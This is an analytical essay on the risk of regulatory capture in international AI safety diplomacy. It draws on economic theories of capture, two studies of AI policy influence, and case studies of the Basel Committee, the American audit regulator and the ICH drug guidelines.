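# Industry access and the risk of regulatory capture in international AI safety diplomacy

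## What regulatory capture means and how it is detected

Governments that want to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need knowledge of how the systems work, people able to test them, and access to the models, all of which the companies building them have. Since 2023, governments have brought those companies into their work as advisers, summit guests, testing partners and sources of recruits. Industry access means any opportunity for a company to meet, advise, staff or supply information to a public body. Regulatory capture is a narrower term for a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on the people who make or enforce the policy. Access makes capture possible but is not itself capture, and outsiders often struggle to tell when access has led to capture.

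Much of the diplomacy runs through a series of summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focusing on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and the next is due in Geneva in 2027. Several governments also set up AI safety institutes, technical bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

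### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in a 1971 article that treated regulation as a product firms obtain from government because it is worth money to them. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". On Stigler's account, firms mainly want protection from competitors. His examples included state weight limits on trucks, which benefited the railways, and occupational licensing, which shuts out anyone without the licence. Drawing on Mancur Olson, a theorist of collective action, Stigler argued that industries tend to win such contests because each firm has more at stake than each customer. If a rule costs ten million customers five dollars a year each and brings five firms ten million dollars each, the totals are equal, but only the firms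 have enough at stake to hire lobbyists.

Dickinson (2026) applies this argument to AI policy in *Law Proofing the Future*. Dickinson argues that statutes aimed at one technology spread their costs across many people and concentrate their benefits among a few, so the largest technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them and become more entrenched. Dickinson would write few new rules and rely on general law, such as tort, contract and fraud.

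A legislature may fail to punish a regulator that serves the industry because the regulator knows things the legislature does not, as Laffont and Tirole (1988) explained in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. Their model, published in its final form in 1991, includes a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm makes each unit at a cost of β − e, where β stands for its technology and e for its managers' effort to cut costs. The technology is either good (low β) or poor (high β). The firm knows which, but Congress sees only the resulting cost, so a firm with good technology can pass for one with poor technology. If Congress expects a firm with poor technology to make an effort of e, the better firm can reach the same cost with an effort of only e − Δβ, where Δβ is the gap between the two technologies. It keeps the difference, ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ), where ψ measures how burdensome effort is.

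The agency's job is to close that gap. With probability p it discovers the true technology and gains evidence, which it can show to Congress or hide but cannot forge. Otherwise it learns nothing. When the agency finds that the technology is good, the firm stands to lose its hidden profit, so it has a reason to reward the agency for staying silent. Outright bribes are uncommon. Laffont and Tirole list subtler rewards: the hope of a later job in the industry, personal friendships, freedom from public criticism, and contributions to politicians who influence the agency. Giving the agency a dollar's worth of benefit this way costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. If λ is 1, a firm hiding a profit of $100 million can offer the agency benefits worth up to $50 million.

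Congress can prevent capture by rewarding the agency for what it reports, by more than the firm would offer for its silence, or by reducing what the firm gains from capture. Laffont and Tirole found that the threat of capture pushes Congress towards contracts that cover more of the firm's costs and reward cost-cutting less, because such contracts leave the firm less profit to hide. The threat therefore reduces efficiency even if no official ever takes a favour. They also found that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress uninformed. The model assumes that Congress pursues only the general welfare, which they concede is an oversimplification. It also assumes that the agency's chance of learning how efficient the firm is depends on its investigation budget. A safety institute that can test only the models companies agree to share is in a weaker position than the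 agency in the model, because the companies partly control its chance of learning what it needs to know.

Firms can gain influence over a regulator by giving it too much information as well as too little. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) examines American environmental rule-making, where the law requires an agency to consider everything that interested parties submit but does nothing to limit how much they submit. Letters, meetings, formal comments and petitions for reconsideration pile up. Groups with less money drop out, and those that remain need only wear their opponents down. Wagner adds that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, or when nobody is trying to manipulate the process. The term "information capture" has since been used more broadly for influence that industry gains because officials depend on it for facts,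 data and ways of framing a problem. This broader sense fits AI better, because AI regulators usually complain that companies disclose too little.

Officials may also take the industry's side sincerely. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that material self-interest alone cannot explain how American bank regulators behaved in the two decades before the crash. According to an article in ProMarket, an online magazine on economics and regulation, Kwak identified three channels of influence, through which regulators lean towards the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people in their social circle.

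One of Kwak's cases shows how hard it is to establish such influence. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed two rules that would shield those banks from more state laws. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The office kept the core of the plan. Kwak nonetheless declines to say that banks had unambiguously captured their regulators. A policy that was sound when officials chose it can still end badly, because its results depend partly on chance. Reasonable people could also disagree at the time about whether many of the deregulatory decisions served the public interest, since cheaper and more plentiful credit was a plausible goal. Kwak finds other conduct harder to defend, such as when another agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let the lender IndyMac backdate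 a capital injection to look sounder than it was.

### Barriers to entry and weakened rules

Stigler described incumbents that wanted more regulation, but most of the concern in recent decades has been about firms that wanted less. Carpenter and Moss distinguish the two in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). In entry-barrier capture, firms obtain rules that keep newcomers out. In what they call corrosive capture, firms weaken the rules that bind them, or their enforcement, below what the legislature intended or the public interest requires. They suggest that firms should find it easier to unite behind corrosive capture, because lower compliance costs help every company in an industry, while a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others.

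The distinction matters for AI. A licence for frontier models that only the largest developers could afford might be an entry barrier. A voluntary commitment, a public pledge that no law enforces, might be corrosive if it replaced a statute that would otherwise have passed. An observer who knows only Stigler's theory will look for capture in strict rules and miss cases where capture kept a rule from being written.

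Carpenter and Moss also grade capture by severity. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if there were no regulation, or if the policy and agency were completely replaced. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains overall. Stigler and many successors moved quickly from finding capture to recommending deregulation. If most capture is weak, as Carpenter and Moss believe, deregulation would usually remove regulation that still benefits the public on balance.

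### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would satisfy popular demand for supervision while the supervision stayed "almost entirely nominal". The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, but writers have long quoted it as proof that the railways controlled their regulator.

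Carpenter and Moss make a similar point about the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noted in 1992 that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust. Viscusi inferred that the firms, having paid to comply, now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because of inertia, because the American system makes any law hard to change, or because the public likes it. Every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for beneficiaries will always find some.

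They ask instead for three things. A claim of capture should give a model of the public interest clear enough for a critic to show it wrong. It should show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. And it should show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive, or that it happened to benefit, is not enough.

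*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, calls its definition "exceptionally demanding" and observes that the editors themselves can name hardly any case that uncontroversially meets it. Their nearest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes until Congress abolished it, but even there they consider the industry's role hard to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that cultural capture has the same problem, because regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause. Another ProMarket article notes that researchers lack agreed measures of capture and unbiased auditors to apply them.

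The requirement to show intent is the most contestable part of the standard. It excludes the inadvertent flooding that Wagner described, as well as cultural capture unless firms deliberately set out to shape regulators' outlook. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases because they consider over-diagnosis the more common error. But for a body that depends on companies for nearly all its information, it is at least as reasonable to worry about missing real cases, since that dependence can skew its decisions without anyone planning it. Documented intent is strong evidence of capture, but the harm to the public is the same without intent.

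### Two studies of AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, adapted this literature to AI. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence exerted through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, a policy failure without industry involvement is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a policy that benefits the public. They sorted the possible channels of influence into 15 mechanisms, including the revolving door, in which people move between public bodies and the companies those bodies oversee. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States.

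| Family | Mechanisms | What the interviewees reported |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | 13 interviews named advocacy; one named obstruction, in standards bodies |
| Incentive shaping | Donations and gifts; private threats; revolving door | Four named donations and gifts; none named threats; opinions on the revolving door differed |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | 15 named agenda-setting, nine information management and one overload |
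| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | Seven worried about deference to status; none thought regulators identified with the AI industry |
| Indirect capture | Academic capture; capture of private regulators; public relations; media capture | Ten named academic capture |

Agenda-setting ranked first because it influences policy before there is a draft to lobby against. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would mean losing a race with China, steering attention to some harms and away from others, and offering their own safety policies as the template for later rules. Information management covers what companies withhold, such as the contents of training data. Academic capture is indirect. Universities lack the computing power to study large models, so researchers depend on collaboration with companies, and policymakers then consult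 those researchers.

These counts measure what experts noticed, which may differ from what influenced policy. The interviewees saw an early version of the table of mechanisms before they answered, and none worked at a company developing general-purpose models. Most did not think that American AI policy already reflected capture, although many worried about the level of industry influence. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate over regulation is still open.

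Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three mentioned that companies might use regulation to hold back competitors. One of the three thought developers were not yet seeking such protection because they had not commercialised their products, and another thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost billions of dollars. The first reason held in early 2024 but no longer does, so Dickinson's worry about entrenched incumbents deserves more weight now than the interviewees gave it.

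The interviews also showed little agreement about the public interest. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but other goals included innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment. Someone who puts safety first can therefore see capture in a policy that someone who puts growth first considers good government.

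*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, June 2026) examines news coverage for signs of capture. The researchers defined 27 mechanisms in five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around the British, South Korean and French AI summits, and the first period also covered the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The most common categories were attempts to shape public discourse and knowledge, and evasion of existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. Nearly half the articles included an argument that served to justify industry influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

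Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot establish a causal link between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes. The frequencies also depend on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The two annotators of each article first chose exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 cases out of 100 and had none in common in 35. They then settled the labels by consensus. The study's categories are also wider than the two-part definition of capture. A company that ignores copyright law has broken a rule, but no policy has changed unless officials bend the rule or decline to enforce it. The study is useful as a catalogue of where to look for capture, but it gives weaker support to its own conclusion that governments should treat capture as an emergency.

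### Testing for capture in AI diplomacy

Summits and safety institutes mostly produce declarations, pledges and test results, which provide less evidence for detecting capture than statutes and court cases do. Four questions help to sort that evidence: who had access, what changed, whether the change served the public, and what would have happened otherwise.

Access is the easiest to establish. Some governments publish logs of the outside bodies that ministers or officials met, with dates and stated purposes. Lobbying registers record clients, subjects and spending, and declarations of interest cover shareholdings and past employers. These records seldom include what anyone said. Finding out what changed requires comparing an early draft with the final text, or an official's position before and after a meeting. Where companies influenced the agenda itself, there may be no draft to compare,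 and the evidence has to come from subjects that others proposed but the organisers left out.

Judging the public interest requires a stated benchmark. A practical one is the aim that governments announced, which for the early summits and the institutes was to understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. However, companies may have helped to choose that aim. A fair judgement must also consider who else stood to gain or lose, including smaller developers and people already harmed by current systems.

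The last question is the hardest because governments often want what AI companies want, for economic growth or national security, and may reach the same policy unprompted. Company wording that reappears in an official text is good evidence of influence, and so is a difference in outcome between two similar bodies when only one depended on industry. The comparison also has to include having no policy at all. An institute that tests models on terms set by their developers may fall well short of what the public needs and still be better than no testing. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be weak capture, and the institute would be worth repairing.

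## Banks and the Basel Committee, 1974 to 2017

Banking supervisors depended on the knowledge of the firms they oversaw long before AI regulators did, and researchers have had decades to study the results. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes common standards for banks that operate across borders. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich industrial countries, founded it at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Herstatt failed amid turmoil in currency and banking markets. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, hosts the committee in Basel, Switzerland. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the founders wanted to ensure that no bank escaped supervision and that supervision was adequate in every member country. The committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

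The committee's decisions are not legally binding, and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes their adoption in national law as a voluntary commitment. Even so, the committee's first accord on bank capital, in 1988, spread to virtually every country with internationally active banks. The officials who negotiate a Basel standard also run banking supervision at home, so they can carry it into domestic rules themselves. Since 2012, members have also reviewed how faithfully the others implement the standards. Legislators usually have to endorse the resulting rules, but *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) argues that the rules are too technical for legislators to exercise real control.

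### Letting banks measure their own risk

Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks tend to want less capital than supervisors do because borrowing is cheaper, partly because of tax rules and the expectation of government rescue. The 1988 accord required capital worth at least 8 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Supervisors set the weights, which were zero for most government bonds and 100 per cent for corporate loans.

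Suppose a bank lends 100 to a company. At a risk weight of 100 per cent, the loan needs 8 of capital. At 40 per cent, it counts as only 40 of risk-weighted assets and needs 3.2, so the same 8 of capital could support 250 of lending. A bank that can influence the weight therefore gains by estimating a low risk. But a loss of 5 on the original loan, which 8 of capital would cover, would more than wipe out 3.2.

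Supervisors had good reasons to want finer risk weights. Under the 1988 accord, a loan to a blue-chip company required as much capital as a customer's overdraft, so banks had an incentive to choose riskier, higher-yielding assets within each category. They also moved loans off their balance sheets to avoid the requirement. Capital levels rose after the accord but were falling again by the late 1990s.

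Trading risk was the first area in which banks won permission to use their own models. In 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula for losses from changes in market prices. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby group for large international banks, objected that the formula ignored the more sophisticated models that banks already used. These "value-at-risk" models estimate a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. According to Lall, the committee's chairman and the IIF's managing director met at a social occasion in March 1995 and agreed to hold confidential, informal discussions between banks and supervisors. In April the committee endorsed the models, although its own tests had shown that the models produced widely differing capital charges for the same portfolio. It formalized the change in the market-risk amendment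 of January 1996.

The committee began replacing the whole accord in 1998, and one of its stated aims was to keep at least the existing level of capital in the banking system. The IIF had been lobbying since 1997 for banks to be allowed to use internal models for ordinary loans too. Regulators were sceptical at first. Bank of England economists saw "significant hurdles", and two economists at the US Federal Reserve found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The committee's first consultation paper, in June 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs. Lall reports that by mid-2000 every member of the committee had accepted it, and a working group was drafting the details informally with the IIF.

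The final accord, Basel II, appeared in June 2004. It let large banks estimate the probability that each borrower would default, and banks using the most advanced version could also estimate how much they would lose if it did. The committee's formula turned those estimates into a risk weight. Smaller banks, which could not afford such systems, stayed on a standardised approach that relied on outside credit ratings. An official impact study in 2006 projected that the advanced approach would cut minimum capital requirements by an average of 15.5 per cent, contrary to the committee's original aim.

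### Early access and influence

Lall attributes this outcome to timing. Rule-makers become committed to early choices, so groups that learn of the agenda first gain an advantage that latecomers cannot easily undo. The IIF learned of it first through personal ties. Peter Cooke, a former chairman of the committee, had co-founded the IIF, and William McDonough, who chaired the committee for most of the Basel II negotiations, was a friend of its managing director. Before negotiations began, the IIF set up a group to advise on the new accord. American community banks and several developing countries objected to the models after the second draft came out in 2001, but by then the approach was an established part of the accord, and it changed little before 2004.

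This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most claims of capture. Lall can compare the final text with the committee's published aims, its early drafts, and dated industry requests made in between. One former committee member also told Lall that the industry had persuaded the committee to set lower charges for instruments such as credit derivatives, adding that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks". However, Lall chose provisions on which large banks won, and some of those victories were less complete than Lall suggests. For example, Lall lists the "w" factor, a proposed extra charge for risks left over after a bank had hedged a loan, as abolished in 2001. The trade journal Risk reported in *Basel scraps 'w' charge from pillar 1* that the committee moved those risks from minimum requirements to case-by-case review by supervisors. Banks argued that the charge counted the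 same risk twice.

In *Transnational regulatory capture?*, Young (2012) studied the same negotiations through archives and interviews with participants and found a weaker link between access and influence. Lobbyists had unprecedented access, but it did not always give them influence, and their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. The doctoral research behind this argument, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), examined lobbying campaigns internationally and in five countries. It found that no single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed and that conflict among businesses strongly affected the result.

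The two accounts are compatible if large banks won on the provisions that mattered most to them and lost or compromised on others. Later work on a wider set of issues supports that reading. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) uses leaked records of the positions national regulators took on 30 issues in Basel II and its successor, Basel III. A regulator was 30 per cent more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it. Smaller banks had no such effect, even where together they held more of the domestic market, and the link was strongest for regulators who had once worked at large banks. The committee decides unanimously, so one country's objection can weaken a rule for every member.

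Haselmann and colleagues found some dilution on 11 of the 30 issues, counting a substantial delay as dilution. They favour large banks' influence as the explanation but concede that they cannot clearly separate it from others, such as competition between countries. Large banks therefore had considerable influence over the committee but did not control it. This evidence does not show that Basel II as a whole was captured, but the case for capture on internal models is strong.

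### What banks did with their models

Evidence on whether the concession harmed the public comes from *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013), which followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. It compared each bank's ratio of risk-weighted to total assets before and after supervisors approved its models, allowing for its size, its lending and the state of the economy. The ratio fell by 2.9 percentage points after approval. For the average bank, that was equivalent to raising its capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without adding any capital.

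A fall in reported risk does not prove manipulation, since better models might correctly rate some loans as safer than the old weights implied. But the fall was larger among weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain, and in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers or each oversaw many banks that used models. Among banks that failed between 2007 and 2010, reported risk rose before the failure only at those that did not use the models.

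*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) has a stronger design and uses German records of individual loans. From 2007, German supervisors approved banks' models one portfolio at a time, so a company could have one loan from a bank whose estimate already determined that bank's capital requirement and another from a bank whose estimate did not yet count. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower, which reduced the capital requirement by roughly 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

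The banks seem to have known that these loans were no safer, because they charged similar or higher interest on them. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 per cent more, if the requirement had reflected actual defaults. The underestimates were concentrated in loans made after the reform and were larger where banks had more discretion over their models. The researchers did not find that banks lowered their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system. Banks that adopted the models also expanded lending by about 9 per cent compared with banks that did not. Behn and colleagues did not establish whether the extra lending brought benefits that offset the weaker protection against losses.

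Supervisors had to approve each of these models, but approval was a weak check. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and a slightly optimistic estimate is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. An AI safety institute would face the same problem if it relied on developers' own measurements of the risks of their AI systems.

### The output floor

After the financial crisis, the committee limited how much capital banks could save by using internal models, without banning the models altogether. The agreement of December 2017, set out in the BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017), ended the use of internal models for some risks, restricted it for others and added an "output floor", which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standardised approach would give. If a bank held only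 loans like the one in the example, with a standardised weight of 100 per cent, its models could reduce the capital behind each loan from 8 to 5.8, but not to 3.2.

The floor does not require supervisors to prove that a bank has manipulated its estimates. It survived opposition from large banks and some of their regulators. Andreas Dombret, then head of banking supervision at the Bundesbank, called output floors "a reasonable approach" in October 2015 but was arguing against introducing one by November 2016. Haselmann and colleagues attribute the reversal to concern that Germany's largest bank would fall short of capital. The final agreement shows that a body that has given an industry too much can take some of it back, although the Basel Committee did so only after 13 years and a financial crisis.

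Member countries still have to put the floor into effect. The committee planned to phase the rules in over five years from January 2022, but American regulators first proposed their version in July 2023 and replaced it with a new proposal in March 2026. The new proposal would end the approaches that rely on internal models for the largest banks, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). It would also reduce those banks' main capital requirement by an estimated 4.8 per cent, according to *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* in National Mortgage News. Ending the use of banks' own models therefore does not guarantee a stricter requirement. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on 1 December 2026 to expect a final vote by the end of the year, Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *Bowman*.

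### Examiners inside banks

Supervisors can rely less on what banks report by stationing staff inside them, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. These permanent examiners see more than visitors do, but they work every day among the people they examine. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Staff he interviewed described excessive deference to banks, a search for consensus that weakened criticism, and a reluctance to speak up. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

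Beim's report is candid evidence of cultural capture from inside a regulator. But it has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether examiners became deferential because they worked inside banks or because their own managers discouraged dissent. Moving examiners out of the banks would help only in the first case.

State-chartered banks allow a better comparison, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of them at intervals fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the ratings that each gave the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal supervisors were in charge. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid.

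State supervisors gave more weight to local economic conditions, and some had fewer resources. The study found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. Closeness to a local economy can therefore soften supervision without any personal reward. Rotation limits this effect because a second supervisor soon examines the same bank. It also exposes differences that would not show up in a single supervisor's records.

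### The American audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets, and its funding and membership separate it from the industry. Accounting firms largely reviewed one another's work until the frauds at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to create the board in 2002. A compulsory levy, paid mostly by the listed companies, funds the board, so it does not depend on voluntary contributions from auditors. Exactly two of its five members must be current or former certified public accountants, which gives the board some professional knowledge without giving accountants a majority. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints the members and approves the budget.

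These safeguards did not cover the movement of staff. In 2015 a PCAOB employee, Brian Sweet, left for KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, and took confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. Others at the board later passed on more lists. KPMG staff could then revisit the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG dismissed several people in 2017 after learning of the scheme, and federal prosecutors charged six people the following January. One of them had leaked information while working at the PCAOB and seeking a job at KPMG. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating in its internal training exams.

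The leak helped a firm evade inspection, but it did not change the board's rules. It was a failure of confidentiality and of the revolving door between regulator and industry. The limit on how many of the five board members could be accountants could not prevent it. Advance knowledge of a test would be just as useful to an AI developer, so an institute that recruits from companies needs restrictions on its testers as well as its leaders.

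Independence from the industry also left the PCAOB politically vulnerable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision, and the board survived.

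## Drug companies and drug regulators since 1990

Drug regulators have given companies a more formal part in writing international rules than bank supervisors have. In 1990 the regulators and industry associations of Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which has issued about 70 guidelines on how companies should test, make and monitor medicines. The founders wanted to stop differences between national rules from forcing companies to repeat tests. Hiroshi Onodera of Japan's drug regulator said in a talk reported in *Regulatory science* that meeting each country's requirements takes time, can delay new drugs and may duplicate animal tests.

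Regulators also needed the companies' knowledge. Berman argues in *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* that regulators lack the expertise to write complex, fast-changing standards alone, so they turn to industry and accept a risk of capture. ICH tries to limit that risk by letting companies help draft guidelines but not adopt them.

### How ICH makes a guideline

All ICH members belong to its Assembly, which makes the main decisions. A smaller Management Committee, which also includes regulators and industry, recommends topics and oversees the work. The stages below follow ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) and a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) manual, *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024).

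| Stage | What happens | Who takes part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Members propose topics, the Management Committee ranks them and the Assembly approves some | Regulators and industry |
| Step 1 | A working group of experts drafts the text, and each organisation's lead expert signs it | Regulators and industry |
| Step 2a | The Assembly approves the draft | Regulators and industry |
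| Step 2b | Members adopt the draft for public consultation | Regulators only |
| Step 3 | Regulators collect comments at home, then the working group revises the text and signs it again | Regulators and industry |
| Step 4 | Members adopt the final guideline | Regulators only |
| Step 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect | Regulators only |

The organisation that proposes a topic usually supplies the rapporteur, who leads the drafting and reconciles disagreements between experts. A company association can therefore lead the work. A regulator also chairs each group and can hold meetings without industry, which the FDA expects when the rapporteur is not from a regulator. The European industry association EFPIA has experts in more than 30 groups.

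Regulators can adopt a final guideline over industry's objection, but they have difficulty rewriting one after the working group has signed. According to the FDA, ICH rules then allow only minor editorial changes, and anything more substantial needs new approval from every party. An FDA office that finds a problem after that point must reopen an international agreement. Lall found that early choices were the hardest to undo in the Basel negotiations. If the same is true of drug guidelines, the regulators' exclusive vote at the end protects the public less than it appears to.

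Under ICH's original arrangements, regulators and industry held equal numbers of votes on a steering committee, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018). The international federation of drug manufacturers housed ICH's secretariat and at first paid for it. In 2012, in response to criticism that industry representatives were chairing committees that set standards, ICH reserved those posts for regulators. ICH says its steering committee also agreed that year to give regulators the final say on guidelines, although *Transnational pharmacogovernance* dates that change to the wider reform of 2015.

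The 2015 reform made ICH a legal entity under Swiss law, replaced the steering committee with the Assembly and opened membership to more regulators and industry groups. By June 2021, regulators made up 12 of the 18 members. Lindström-Gommers, then chair of the Assembly, explained in *ICH Reform* (2016) that the reform also planned to replace industry funding with fees from all members. Members still try to reach consensus and vote only when they cannot. Companies kept their seats in the drafting groups, so the reform changed who could settle disagreements more than who wrote the text.

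### The dispute over cancer tests

Critics have focused on changes to animal tests for cancer. Clinical trials are too short to show whether a drug causes cancer over a lifetime, so regulators used to require companies to dose both rats and mice for 18 to 24 months. These studies were especially important for drugs that promote tumours without damaging DNA, because quick laboratory tests on cells do not detect them.

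At ICH, the industry and European regulators proposed dropping the long mouse study, saying that mouse tumours had little relevance to people. The FDA refused, arguing that drugs that cause cancer in more than one species pose the greatest threat to humans. Under a 1997 compromise, a company could replace the mouse study with a six-month test on mice genetically engineered to develop tumours sooner, even though no one had validated such tests for this purpose.

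Abraham and Ballinger (2012), in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, used documents and 53 interviews to trace what happened next. Thirty companies, most of them drug makers, provided the core funding for a $35 million validation programme, and industry held all nine seats on its steering committee. The programme did not consult the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, which one industry supporter dismissed as "political". Of the 21 chemicals the programme tested, 15 do not cause cancer in humans and six do. That selection was better suited to finding false alarms, which can cause a company to lose a product, than missed carcinogens, which can harm patients.

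The programme ran 32 tests on the six human carcinogens. Seventeen detected the carcinogen, nine missed it and six were unclear. A British expert committee concluded that none of the engineered mice could replace the long mouse study, but the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the programme's favourable interpretation. Companies then came to rely mainly on one type of mouse, which lacks a tumour-suppressing gene called p53. By the mid-2000s the p53 test had been negative in all five applications to the EMA that used it and in 16 of the 17 to the FDA. Most of those 16 drugs had tested positive both in cell tests and in long rat studies. The two agencies then recommended testing 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15.

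Defenders of the agencies say regulators were learning as they tried a promising method, found its limits and corrected it. Abraham and Ballinger reply that the weaknesses were already visible in the validation results, so regulators who were simply learning would have acted sooner. They see partial capture, stronger in Europe than in the United States, followed by an effort to repair the agencies' reputations. Their strongest point is that ICH's stated purpose was to harmonise requirements, but there was no difference left to harmonise because regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan had required the same long studies since the late 1970s.

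In earlier work, *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, Abraham and Reed argued that regulators and companies used the language of innovation to justify looser toxicology standards. In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), they found that ICH was speeding up drug development at the expense of safety in cancer testing. The comparison by Wiktorowicz and colleagues also shows that long-term toxicity studies in animals were shortened from 18 months to six in Canada and from 12 to six in Japan.

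This case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof than most claims of capture. It has an identifiable public interest, a change in policy and an industry motive that company scientists acknowledged in interviews. But it does not identify a cancer-causing drug that reached patients because of the change. Long rodent studies are also an imperfect benchmark. A later addendum to the ICH guideline calls for considering whether a long rat study would add anything to the existing evidence, and Van der Laan and Manuppello (2024), in *Reducing animal use in carcinogenicity testing*, expect the addendum to reduce long-term studies in both rats and mice. Van der Laan once worked for the Dutch drug regulator and Manuppello works for a group that promotes alternatives to animal testing, so pressure for shorter testing does not come only from companies.

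Regulators defend ICH mainly on the grounds that it prevents duplicate trials. The FDA says that shared guidelines keep companies from repeating clinical trials and reduce animal testing, and that a common application format lets companies submit the same information in every ICH region. Delays between countries were a problem too. One industry executive told The Medicine Maker that Japanese patients used to wait about three years longer than Europeans or Americans for a new drug, though Japan also took its own steps to shorten the gap. Some duplication remains, since China still requires a further study on local patients for many medicines already tested abroad, according to *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia*.

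Regulators could have gained the benefits of common formats and trial rules without accepting a weaker mouse test, so those benefits do not answer the criticism of the cancer tests. ICH's record therefore supports letting companies help draft rules only if regulators control the validation of new tests. In this case, regulators let the companies fund and manage the validation.

### Review fees and deadlines

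Companies also pay for much of the review of their products. The US Congress introduced this system with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, when the FDA was short of staff and reviews often took more than two years. A company pays a fee when it applies, whether or not the agency approves the drug. Payment is compulsory, as with the levy that funds American audit oversight, so a company cannot punish the FDA for a decision by withholding money.

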